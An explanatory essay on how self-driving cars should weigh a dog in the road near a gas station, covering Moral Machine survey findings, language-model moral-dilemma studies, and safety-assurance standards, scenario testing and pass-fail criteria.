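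The biggest survey of what people say a driverless car should do is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories.

Each visitor saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had suddenly failed, and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Either choice would kill one group of characters and spare another. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reprints a typical dilemma. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl at a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills its passengers, a woman and two elderly people.

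The website drew the members of each group from 20 characters, including a dog and a cat. A session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the rest covered six comparisons, with two dilemmas for each: species, age, gender, fitness, social status and number of lives. In the species dilemmas, one group was all pets and the other was the same number of humans. The website also varied who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

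With so many features changing at once, a single answer reveals little. Someone who spares a girl and kills an old man may have been thinking about age, gender or the traffic light. But because the website combined the features at random, the others largely even out over millions of answers. Awad and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of each feature separately, with a method called conjoint analysis. For species, the effect is

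ΔP = P(spared, if human) − P(spared, if pet)

Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and the share of decisions that spared the humans is (1 + ΔP)/2. Awad and colleagues show the species effect only as a bar on a chart, where it is among the three largest. bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, give it as about 0.6, so roughly four in five decisions spared the humans. The table converts some other effects the same way, using their rounded figures for status and pedestrians.

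| Preference | ΔP | Approximate share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | 80% |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 | 75% |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.3 | 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 55% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) turns the preference for saving people over pets into a rule for testing driving software, on the grounds that almost all respondents shared it. That overstates the result, since respondents saved the pets in about one decision in five. Some respondents may have been playing around, because the site was designed as a game.

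The size of the preference for people over pets also depends on the study's design. The main results include no species dilemmas with pets on both sides, where species couldn't influence the choice. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such dilemmas equal weight would halve the effect. The preference for people would remain, but it would no longer look so much larger than the preference for staying on course.

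The preference for humans also varied by country. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their respondents' answers into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. People in the Southern cluster, mainly Latin America along with France and some countries under French influence, had a much weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The clusters are based on standardised scores, which compare countries with one another, so a low score doesn't mean people there preferred to save pets.

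Of all the characters, visitors spared the cat least often, the criminal second least and the dog third least. This comparison used random dilemmas with a single character on one side. Visitors spared a lone cat 16 percentage points less often than a lone adult. That gap seems small next to the species effect, probably because a lone character often faced a larger group, so visitors would often have sacrificed the adult too.

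The website's visitors chose to take part, and most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population by age, gender, income and education, the strongest preferences hardly changed. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who seek out this kind of website and people who don't.

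### What the dilemmas left out

The Moral Machine did not test a case like the gas station. Its visitors knew who would die, and the only object a car could crash into was a concrete barrier. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this certainty is technologically unrealistic, but they needed it to keep the project manageable. Because the outcomes were certain and didn't include property damage, visitors couldn't say whether a car should risk a fire to save a dog. They also couldn't choose to brake, which is the best response to the dog near the gas station.

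The forced choice is too coarse for a planner, even as a measure of how much a dog matters. A visitor who thinks a dog's life is worth half a human life and one who thinks it is worth a millionth will both save one human over one dog. The break-even weights for the dog's death ranged from 1/133 to 1/2 of a serious human injury, and knowing that most people value a human above a dog isn't enough to determine where they fall relative to that range.

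### Changing the question

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine's results came partly from forcing people to discriminate. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which group a car should kill, while others could also answer that it should treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women over men, but 97.9 per cent of those given the extra option wanted the car to treat men and women equally.

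The wording may have increased support for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues replied that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. An equally accurate third answer would have been that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had asked whether the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender. The wording therefore affects the size of the majority, but it can't account for the preference for treating men and women equally.

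Bigman and Gray left out the question about humans and animals, but the Moral Machine collected some evidence on it. After the dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each preference, with equal treatment in the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preference for humans over pets stayed strong, while the preference for people of higher status disappeared. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier answers, which probably kept some people close to those answers. Even so, people seem much more willing to defend ranking humans above pets than ranking executives above the homeless.

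In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Björn Meder and colleagues asked participants to judge a car that could either brake in its lane or swerve. Either choice might hit someone, and the chance was sometimes known and sometimes unknown. Participants tended to see braking in the lane as a reasonable default, even when swerving had the lower expected harm. After learning that the car had hit somebody, they also judged it more consistently if it had stayed in its lane. This is better evidence about the gas station case than the Moral Machine's 53 per cent, which came from scenarios where the car couldn't brake. But the study involved collisions with people, so it can only suggest how participants would judge a car that braked and killed a dog.

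In a virtual-reality experiment published in 2017, Leon Sütfeld and colleagues had volunteers steer a car towards one of two obstacles, which could be people, animals or inanimate objects. A single scale of value described the volunteers' choices well, but the choices became less consistent under time pressure. A driver's split-second swerve is therefore a poor guide to what that driver would want software to do. The experiment couldn't show how people rank a gas pump, because the harm from hitting one depends mostly on what happens afterwards.

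### Objections to trolley surveys

Some philosophers object to the dilemmas themselves. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich argued that such cases are rare because the car must be unable to avoid a crash but still controllable enough to determine who is hit. The stopping and swerving distances for the dog support him, because on a city street a car that is too close to stop in time is usually too close to swerve. Himmelreich thought ethicists should instead study ordinary driving, such as how a car approaches a crossing. One company's software makes such decisions millions of times, so a small increase in risk can injure many people.

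Awad and colleagues reply that society has to agree on what a car should do in a dilemma, however rarely one occurs. That is a fair response to the complaint about rarity, but it doesn't show that the survey answers apply to ordinary driving. In 2019, three members of the team, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, gave a better reply using the example of bull bars, the metal frames that some drivers fit to the front of their cars. These protect the people inside the car but make a collision more dangerous for pedestrians. Nobody chooses a victim when fitting a bull bar, yet over many crashes it changes who gets hurt. The same is true of driving software, so the trade-offs are real even if no single crash looks like a trolley problem. But this reply also partly supports Himmelreich's point, because it is a reason to ask people about speeds and following distances, which the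 Moral Machine didn't do.

In 2016, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids listed three differences between trolley problems and crash software. First, a bystander at a trolley switch decides alone and on the spot, while engineers, companies and regulators decide in advance for a whole fleet. Second, trolley problems leave out legal and moral responsibility, which matters a great deal after a real crash. Third, the bystander knows what each choice will do, while a car can only estimate how likely each outcome is.

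Surveys can deal with the last difference by stating probabilities, as Meder's did. Responsibility is harder to include. At the gas station, the dog's owner may have let it off the lead, the woman has done nothing wrong, and the passengers chose to ride in a driverless car. People might care about all of this, but the Moral Machine included little about responsibility beyond whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

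### Language models with the same choice

Researchers have also given such choices to language models, which some developers now use in driving software. In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models direct tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel. In one example, the tractor started with 208 units. Depending on the model, the tractors drove over 0.4 to 98.8 per cent of the animals in their path.

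The instructions mattered more than the choice of model. One version told the models that their crew would be scored partly on its morality, without defining the term. Of the six models that reason before answering, five killed fewer than 6 per cent of the animals under this version. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the mention of morality, all six killed more than 84 per cent. Adding four lines to the moral version about how the tractor worked raised the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 3 to 18 per cent. Adding neutral text of the same length made no difference.

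Brazilek and colleagues conclude that every killing was a choice, because the models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor. Avoiding rocks shows that the models understood the controls and the costs, but it is weaker evidence that they understood what would happen to the animal. The most careful model, GPT-5.6 Terra, killed only three animals, all boars, and once explained that a boar was "safe to pass per briefing". That looks more like a misreading of its instructions than indifference to boars.

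Unlike in the Moral Machine, saving an animal in this experiment used only a little extra fuel and put no person at risk, so the experiment measured whether the models gave animals any weight at all. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because they treated farm animals as property. The same distinction might lead a car's software to spare a dog it took for a pet more often than one it took for a stray.

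Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. He treated each model's nine preferences as a point in space and measured its distance from the human average. The distance D shrank as the model's size S grew:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

A model ten times larger is about 21 per cent closer to people, since 10^(−0.10) is 0.79. Model size explained about half of the variation in distance. Takemoto notes that nobody has tested whether a shorter distance means better judgement in real situations.

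A short distance from human preferences isn't always desirable. Suppose a model matches the human average on species, number of lives, legality and everything else, but ignores age, gender, fitness and social status. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto round the human effects for those four features to 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The model's distance from the human average would be √(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.6. This would count as poor agreement, although German law requires a car to ignore such features when every option endangers someone's life.

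Many of the 52 models that bin Ahmad and Takemoto compared favoured humans over animals more strongly than people did. GPT-4 spared the humans more than 95 per cent of the time (a species effect above 0.9), against about 80 per cent for people. In the GPT-3.5 family, the share fell from 85 per cent in early versions to 60 per cent in later ones (effects of 0.7 and 0.2). The first study in this series, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), had covered only four models, too few to learn much about the effect of updates.

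These results can't be used to predict what a driverless car would do. The models read a description of the scene and had as long as they needed, while a car has to recognise the dog from its sensors and respond within a second. The results still give a carmaker that uses a language model a reason to repeat its tests with animals whenever it updates the model or edits the instructions, even if the edits have nothing to do with animals.

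### How much an animal should count

A model that matched human preferences perfectly would also copy any human disregard for animals. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* found that models could reliably recognise speciesist statements, which treat animals as less important because of their species, but that most didn't judge those statements to be wrong. According to the paper, this is weak evidence that matching software to human preferences doesn't protect animals' interests. Every survey described here has the same problem, because the dog can't answer even though it has the most to lose.

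The philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse argue in *AI ethics: the case for including animals* (2022) that developers should count animals' interests directly. They start from the claim that any being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. They hold that species, like race, makes no moral difference in itself, so equal suffering deserves equal weight whoever feels it. On their view, a planner that gives no weight to harming a dog, such as the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, leaves out a real harm.

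This doesn't make the dog equal to the woman at the pump. Singer has long accepted that killing a being with plans for its future can be worse than killing one without. Someone convinced by the argument might count the dog's death as a tenth of a serious human injury. In the five situations whose break-even weights were calculated earlier, that person would swerve in three and brake in the two where someone is standing close enough to be hit by the swerving car. Someone who counts the dog's death as a thousandth of a serious injury would brake in all five. At the gas station, swerving is the better choice only if the dog's death counts for more than half of a serious injury. Some dog owners might accept that weight, since it compares a death with an injury that someone survives.

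Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist in Switzerland, has argued against letting cars weigh human victims against each other, but he thinks machines can make simple moral decisions about animals. He has drawn decision trees for animal-friendly machines, including a driverless car, and worked on a prototype vacuum cleaner that stops for ladybirds. A car built on this idea could check for an animal ahead and anyone close behind, and brake if the road behind is clear. Such a rule would save many animals without assigning a value to a dog's life, but it doesn't cover cases where a car is close behind, when that value would matter.

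The case for putting people strictly first is partly moral and partly practical. The American philosopher Carl Cohen argued that rights belong only to members of a community who can make moral claims on one another, which animals can't do. On this view, a carmaker has a duty not to endanger the woman at the pump, but owes the dog at most some kindness. The usual objection is that babies can't make moral claims either. Cohen replied that rights belong to humans as a kind, whatever a particular human can do. Critics think this assumes that species matters, which is the point in dispute.

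The practical part of the argument is stronger for cars because perception software makes mistakes. A car that is allowed to endanger people to save a dog can also endanger them to save a plastic bag it mistakes for a dog. A rule against accepting any significant risk to people for an animal's sake avoids this, and testers can check fairly easily whether a car follows it. People who disagree about animals in theory could therefore agree that a car should slow down beside a queue, brake hard when the road behind is clear, and stay off an occupied forecourt. They would still disagree about whether it should brake hard with another car close behind.

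### From answers to limits

Researchers could survey people about that disagreement directly. Suppose they tell respondents that braking in the lane will certainly kill the dog, while swerving will certainly save it but has a stated chance of seriously injuring a bystander. Someone who accepts a chance of 1 in 1,000 but refuses 1 in 100 treats the dog's death as between 1/1,000 and 1/100 as bad as a serious injury. This would favour braking in the starting case, where the break-even weight was 1/80. It wouldn't settle the case with a car close behind, where the break-even weight was 1/133, so the researchers would also need to ask about chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

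Such answers would be unreliable. Many people respond to a risk of 1 in 1,000 much as they do to a risk of 1 in 10,000, although the first is ten times as large. They may also want other people's cars to behave differently from their own. In 2016, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that protected passengers.

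Surveys are more useful for finding behaviour the public won't tolerate. If more than nine people in ten reject a car that considers gender, and the result holds when the question is reworded, a company has good reason to expect an outcry if it sells one. But a ranking can mislead even for this purpose. The cat came last in the Moral Machine, yet many San Francisco residents were furious when a Waymo killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat, in 2025. They thought the car should have avoided the cat, not that a cat matters more than a person, and no Moral Machine dilemma included a car that could stop.

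## How safety assurance covers rare hazards

Before releasing a car, developers need to know how it would respond to a dog in the road beside a gas station. Waiting for test cars to encounter one would take far too long, so developers try to work out in advance what could go wrong and build tests for it.

### Why waiting takes too long

If a car has probability λ of failing in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − λ)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the car has to drive far enough that this chance falls to 5 per cent:

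(1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − λ) ≈ 3/λ

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to road deaths. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

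Showing that cars handle the dog safely takes longer. If one dog runs out at short range per million miles, and 1 per cent of these dogs do so beside a gas station, a car meets the combination once per 100 million miles. Waymo's 220 million miles would include about two cases. To show that its cars mishandle fewer than one case in ten, a developer has to show a failure rate below one per billion miles. That takes 3 billion miles without a failure, or about 137 years for the hundred cars. A single failure along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion miles.

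The formula also assumes that the car never changes, but developers update their software every few weeks. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that this assumption is usually wrong but still finds the formula useful for exposing overconfident claims. The contributor also objects that the formula treats mileage as the only evidence about a car. Developers take precautions before they build a car, so the miles add to whatever confidence they already had. For a hazard this rare, nearly all of the confidence must come from work done before release.

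### Finding the hazards

Safety assurance starts by describing the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* describes a University of Waterloo scheme with five areas: road structure, road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions. A developer can use weather forecasts to keep its cars out of snow, but it can't limit them to city streets without dogs.

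Two international standards guide the search for hazards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken brake sensor. ISO 21448 deals with design weaknesses in cars that are working as intended, such as software that can't recognise a small dog. Engineers use the term "triggering conditions" for the circumstances that expose such a weakness.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazardous scenarios, the developer improves the design or restricts where the car drives until the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must also look for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that few are left. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that nobody can anticipate every rare case, yet the standard requires an estimate of how much risk those cases add.

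Volvo came across such a scenario in Australia. Its Large Animal Detection system, a driver-assistance feature on the 2017 S90 and XC90, detected deer, elk and caribou. According to Matthews (2017), the system used the ground to judge distance, so a kangaroo seemed further away than it was in mid-hop and closer when it landed.

Simple geometry shows how large the error can be. Suppose a camera at height h estimates distance from where an animal's feet appear to touch a flat road. If the animal is really at distance D with its feet at height j, the estimate is

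D′ = D × h/(h − j)

To a camera mounted 1.3 metres above the ground, a kangaroo 30 metres away with its feet half a metre off the ground seems to be 49 metres away. When it lands, it seems to jump 19 metres closer. For a dog 15 metres away, bounding 10 centimetres off the ground, the error is just over a metre. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, so they don't make this mistake.

The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) reports that Volvo sent safety experts to Australia in 2015 to film kangaroos, because the country has some 20,000 kangaroo accidents a year. The original design still did not account for how hopping affects the distance estimate. Listing kangaroos as a hazard would not have revealed this problem unless somebody had also asked how they move. Volvo's technical manager in Australia said the problem would not delay self-driving cars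 there, according to Mogg in Digital Trends.

*Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) describes a more methodical way to search for hazards. Czarnecki combines words such as "exploding", "illegal" and "unsecured" with the names of everything found on or near a road, then looks for real videos of the results. His catalogue now has 347 hazards, including exploding manholes, skydivers landing on the road and a car driving off with the fuel hose still in its tank. About 100 came from the word combinations, and most of the others came from the videos.

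The catalogue includes large animals entering a vehicle's path and collisions with fixed objects, but it has no separate entries for dogs or gas pumps. The method could easily add them, since its word list includes "unsupervised", which suggests a loose dog, and "leaking", which suggests a damaged pump. Combining the two would take another step, because each entry describes one hazard and the danger at the gas station is that the car avoids the dog and hits a pump.

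System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits that step better because it examines the car's own actions. For each action, analysts consider what happens if the car fails to take it, takes it when doing so is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or ends it too soon.

| Error | Braking | Steering right |
|---|---|---|
| Car doesn't do it when needed | It hits the dog | It hits a dog that it could have passed on clear road |
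| Car does it when dangerous | The car behind hits it | It reaches the woman or the pump |
| Car does it too late | It hits the dog at speed | It hits the dog and then mounts the kerb |
| Car stops doing it too soon | The dog turns back into its path | It clips the dog while straightening |

Developers next rate each hazard. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), ISO 21448 uses three scales from ISO 26262: severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3. Controllability is how easily the people involved could still prevent the harm. In ISO 26262, the three ratings together determine how rigorous the development must be, from level A to level D.

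*SAFARI* (2026), a test of how well language models do this work, includes an example similar to the dog. A pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that is travelling at 40 km/h and slowing. A human expert rated the hazard E4, S3 and C1, which gives level B. The language model rated controllability as C3, which gives level D, because its rating was based on how bad the collision would be and didn't account for the distance available. The expert's rating is reasonable, since even a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop in about 24 metres, but a robotaxi has no driver who could step in.

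The severity scale grades injuries to people, so analysts who rate only the event "car hits dog" will usually give it S0 and analyse it no further. They will probably give S3 to "car swerves onto an occupied forecourt to avoid a dog". A developer that skips the actions in the table could therefore conclude that dogs are not a safety problem, and never examine what its cars do to avoid them.

### Foreseeable and preventable

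ISO 34502, another international standard, describes how to test driverless systems with scenarios. Under this standard, the car should avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful human driver could prevent. It applies to limited-access highways, and its basic traffic scenarios mostly involve other vehicles, for example cutting in or slowing down. A dog on a city street beside a gas station is outside its scope, but a developer could apply the same test there.

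de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, turned both words into numbers. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and wrote the method for a UN regulation on automatic lane keeping that uses the same phrase. They count a scenario as foreseeable if a car would meet it often enough. For each category of scenario, they use recorded driving to estimate how often it occurs and how its details vary, such as the distance at which another car cuts in. They then find the range of details that satisfies

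E[n] × (1 − P) = ε

E[n] is the expected number of encounters per hour, P is the probability that an encounter falls within the range, and ε is the rate below which the regulator excuses the developer.

At an average of 25 mph, one dog per million miles is one per 40,000 hours. If the regulator sets ε at one per 4 million hours, 1 − P is 0.01. The developer may then ignore the most extreme 1 per cent of cases, such as dogs that appear almost under the bumper, but has to plan for the rest.

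The answer changes if the developer treats dogs beside gas stations as a separate category. A car meets one only once per 4 million hours, which is exactly the threshold, so under the formula the developer doesn't have to plan for any of them. A developer could make almost any hazard look unforeseeable by splitting categories finely enough. De Gelder and Op den Camp assume somebody has already sorted the scenarios into suitable categories, so a regulator using their method would need to control the sorting as well as the threshold.

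One method simulates a skilled, attentive driver many times in the same situation to determine whether a collision is preventable. It gives a probability instead of the yes or no that earlier methods gave, because the driver doesn't respond identically every time.

A driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds needs about 21 metres to stop from 30 mph, while the software needs 15.3. If the dog appears 18 metres ahead and a driverless car hits it, the collision would count as unpreventable under this test, even though the car had room to stop. But a careful driver might already have slowed to 20 mph beside the queue, and would then need only 11 metres. Whether the collision counts as preventable therefore depends on how the simulated driver was driving before the dog appeared.

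### Building the test

Engineers build a scenario in three stages. They start with a functional scenario, which describes the situation in words, such as a dog running out of a queue beside a gas station. They then give each detail a range of values to make a logical scenario, and choose an exact value from every range to make a concrete scenario that a computer can run. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) gives a precise example that combines at least 20 mm of rain an hour, a curve with a radius of at most 100 metres, a speed of at least 100 km/h, and a vehicle ahead that brakes.

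The dog scenario might use these values:

| Detail | Values to test |
|---|---|
| Size of dog | 5, 15 or 30 kg |
| Movement | Stops, trots across, sprints across, or turns back |
| Distance when it appears | 8, 12, 15, 20, 30 or 40 metres |
| Traffic behind | None, or a car 10 or 20 metres back |
| Kerb | 15 cm high, or lowered for a driveway |
| Forecourt | Clear, pump only, pump and person, or pump and parked car |
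| Road surface | Dry or wet |

These values produce 3,456 combinations. At 15 seconds each, a single computer running in real time could simulate them all in under 15 hours. If each test required a real encounter, a fleet would have to drive about 346 billion miles. But every new detail multiplies the total, and adding four kinds of lighting would bring it to 13,824. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) identifies this combination of rare events and a huge number of possible details as the root cause of the difficulty in making driverless cars safe. Testers can't try every combination, so they usually run more tests in the ranges where a crash is likely.

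The table doesn't specify the car's speed because the software should set it during the test, which should begin well before the queue. If the tester fixed the speed at 30 mph, a car that would have slowed to 20 mph would get no credit for slowing down, its best safety measure.

Tests also mustn't give the software advance warning of hazards. *Ozone* (2026) describes tests in which researchers rebuilt real road hazards in simulation, added bad weather, poor light and objects that block the view, and sent the car through with no information about what was coming. They stored the roads and movements in standard file formats, so other developers could run the same scenes.

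### What should count as a pass

A test that only checks whether the car hit the dog would reward dangerous driving. A car that swerved over the kerb and stopped half a metre from the woman would pass, so developers who tuned their software to this test would train it to swerve. A car that never detected the dog would also pass if the dog got across in time. A car that braked from 30 mph to 4 mph and bumped the dog would fail, although no available move was safer for everyone.

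A better set of criteria would judge the car's choices as well as the result. The figures here are only illustrative.

| The car passes only if | Bad driving that this catches |
|---|---|
| It travels at no more than 25 mph beside the queue | Relying on a swerve instead of slowing down |
| It stays off the forecourt when a person or pump is within reach | Missing the dog by luck while endangering someone |
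| It avoids the dog whenever it has room to stop and the road behind is clear | Treating dogs as too unimportant to brake for |
| Otherwise, it hits the dog at no more than 3 mph above the lowest speed safe braking allows | Giving up because a collision is unavoidable |
| It doesn't brake harder than necessary with a car close behind | Causing a rear-end crash that gentler braking would have avoided |

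Testers must also decide how many runs are enough. Suppose a car always swerves, misses the dog every time and seriously injures somebody in 1 per cent of cases. In 100 varied runs, it has a 37 per cent chance of injuring nobody. The 3/λ rule applies to test runs as well as miles, so it takes about 300 runs without an injury to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. On its first run, this car would fail the criterion about staying off the forecourt.

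Regulators may also want a limit on how often injuries happen on the road. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes setting a maximum rate for each level of severity. Testers multiply how often cars meet a scenario by the chance of an event that severe, which they average over all versions of the scenario according to how common each one is. For a serious injury, the condition is

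e × Σ p(x) P(injury | x) ≤ λ

Here, e is how often a car meets the scenario, p(x) is the share of encounters with the exact details x, and λ is the maximum rate.

Suppose testers divide the dog scenario into three versions and measure these risks, which are again invented:

| Dog appears at | Share of encounters | Chance of serious injury to a person | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 m | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
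| 12 to 20 m | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |
| Less than 12 m | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The contributions add up to 0.0026 serious injuries per encounter, and the closest tenth of the dogs account for more than three-quarters of that total. With one encounter per 100 million miles, that makes one serious injury per 38 billion miles. If the limit is one per 10 billion miles, the car's rate is about a quarter of the limit.

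But the car that always swerves also passes, because its 1 per cent risk works out at exactly one injury per 10 billion miles. Even a car that injured somebody every time it met a dog beside a gas station would add only one injury per 100 million miles to the 77 that Kalra and Paddock give for American drivers. Almost any behaviour looks acceptable when testers multiply its risk by the frequency of such a rare scenario, which is a good reason to keep the criteria about behaviour alongside any limit on the injury rate.

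TNO developed another way to calculate such risks. In *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021) multiplied exposure, severity and controllability for each class of scenario. They estimated exposure from recordings of experienced drivers on a set route and used simulations for the other two. Developers can use the result to compare different dangers, such as a car cutting in and a car braking ahead, and work on the larger one first. In *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos treat the remaining risk as an important measure of whether a car is ready for public roads.

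*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) adopts the general idea but argues that exposure depends on the system itself. A car that moves away from queues, for example, will meet fewer dogs at short range than the human drivers did. The paper also calls the treatment of controllability and the accuracy of the simulations debatable. Exposure to rare hazards is also hard to measure, because 100 hours of recordings would almost certainly contain no dog at short range. The developer would have to estimate it from other data, perhaps insurance claims or records of loose dogs.

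### The safety case

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers how a developer combines this evidence and requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

In the dog example, the developer might claim that loose animals beside gas stations pose an acceptable risk to people. It would support this with narrower claims: the car slows beside queues, it recognises dogs as small as 5 kg at 15 metres, and it never enters an occupied forecourt in an emergency. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as simulations, track tests and checks that the map marks every forecourt. If one claim is false, for example because a new gas station isn't on the map, the developer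 can trace which conclusions depended on it.

The standard also contains long lists of things to consider. A supporter quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* says developers have to do only "the stuff that matters". The scope text published by UL (2023) includes a car looking for a parking space in a field scattered with cows and hay bales. The text doesn't mention dogs or gas pumps, but UL describes the lists as incomplete and expects developers to add to them. Koopman and Fratrik's (2019) separate checklist includes herds, pets, dangerous wildlife and protected wildlife. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was also one of the main contributors to UL 4600.

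A developer may exclude a hazard from its operational design domain, but it has to show that the exclusion is safe. UL gives the example of a car that isn't supposed to drive in snow. Snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip, so the developer has to explain in the safety case how the car would stop and why it would rarely need to. By the same logic, a developer that excluded streets with loose dogs would still have to explain what the car does when a dog appears.

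UL 4600 excludes ethical issues from its scope, including what level of risk is acceptable and how to compare the severity of different losses, so it doesn't specify how a car should choose between hitting a dog and hitting a gas pump. Two developers could therefore write equally thorough safety cases for cars that accept very different risks to people to save a dog. An assessor could check whether each developer had supported its claims, but couldn't use the standard to judge whether the developer had given the right importance to the dog's life.

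Outsiders may never learn how much weight a developer gave a rare hazard. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company, and the developer doesn't have to publish the safety case. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also keeps the public from checking the safety case's assumptions about things like dogs and gas pumps.

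Safety assurance continues after the cars are released. According to the safety company Edge Case Research (2020), UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to measure whether the car behaves safely and whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. If the developer assumed one dog per million miles and its fleet records one per 200,000, every risk estimate based on that assumption is five times too low. The developer can find this error before a car hits a dog, because the fleet also records the dogs its cars avoid.

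### Hazards that nobody listed

Koopman (2018) argues that rare hazards may together cause much of the danger, even if each is very unlikely. He compares two imaginary cars that both meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, it meets each kind about ten times, so its developer may be able to fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing reveals only 1 per cent of them, and fixing those improves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

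If real roads resemble the second example, fixing failures one by one as they turn up in driving will never make the car safe enough. Limiting the risk from each scenario separately won't help much either. If 100,000 scenarios each caused one serious injury per 10 billion miles, each would meet the limit used above, but together they would cause a serious injury every 100,000 miles.

Developers can reply that a car doesn't need a separate fix for every surprise. A system that detects anything solid in its path and keeps enough room to stop will avoid a dog, a kangaroo or a refrigerator, even if nobody listed them in advance. Tesla has described a network that predicts which parts of the space around the car are occupied, regardless of the type of object. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* partly supports this reply, noting that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult,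 even if it never came up during development. Czarnecki also recommends designing for broad categories of hazard, since nobody can prepare for every instance.

The reply is convincing for the dog, because the car mostly needs to know that something is there and may move, but it is weaker for the gas pump, where the danger depends on what the object is. Czarnecki mentions robotaxis that drove over downed power lines and a pressurised fire hose. Both lie almost flat, so a car that checks only whether it can physically get past will drive over them. Even general-purpose detection relies on assumptions, and something unfamiliar can violate them, as the hopping kangaroo did.

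How well the reply works depends on what percentage of surprises general avoidance can handle, which nobody has published. In Koopman's example, the car would fail once per 10 million miles if general avoidance handled 90 per cent of surprises, and once per 100 million if it handled 99 per cent. Developers could estimate the percentage by testing the car on hazards that outsiders design and the software team has never seen, although invented hazards may differ from those on the road.

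In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman hopes that part of the solution will be remote assistance, in which a person at a screen elsewhere helps a car that can't handle a situation on its own. This could help a car that has stopped in front of a fire hose, but it is too slow for a dog in the road.

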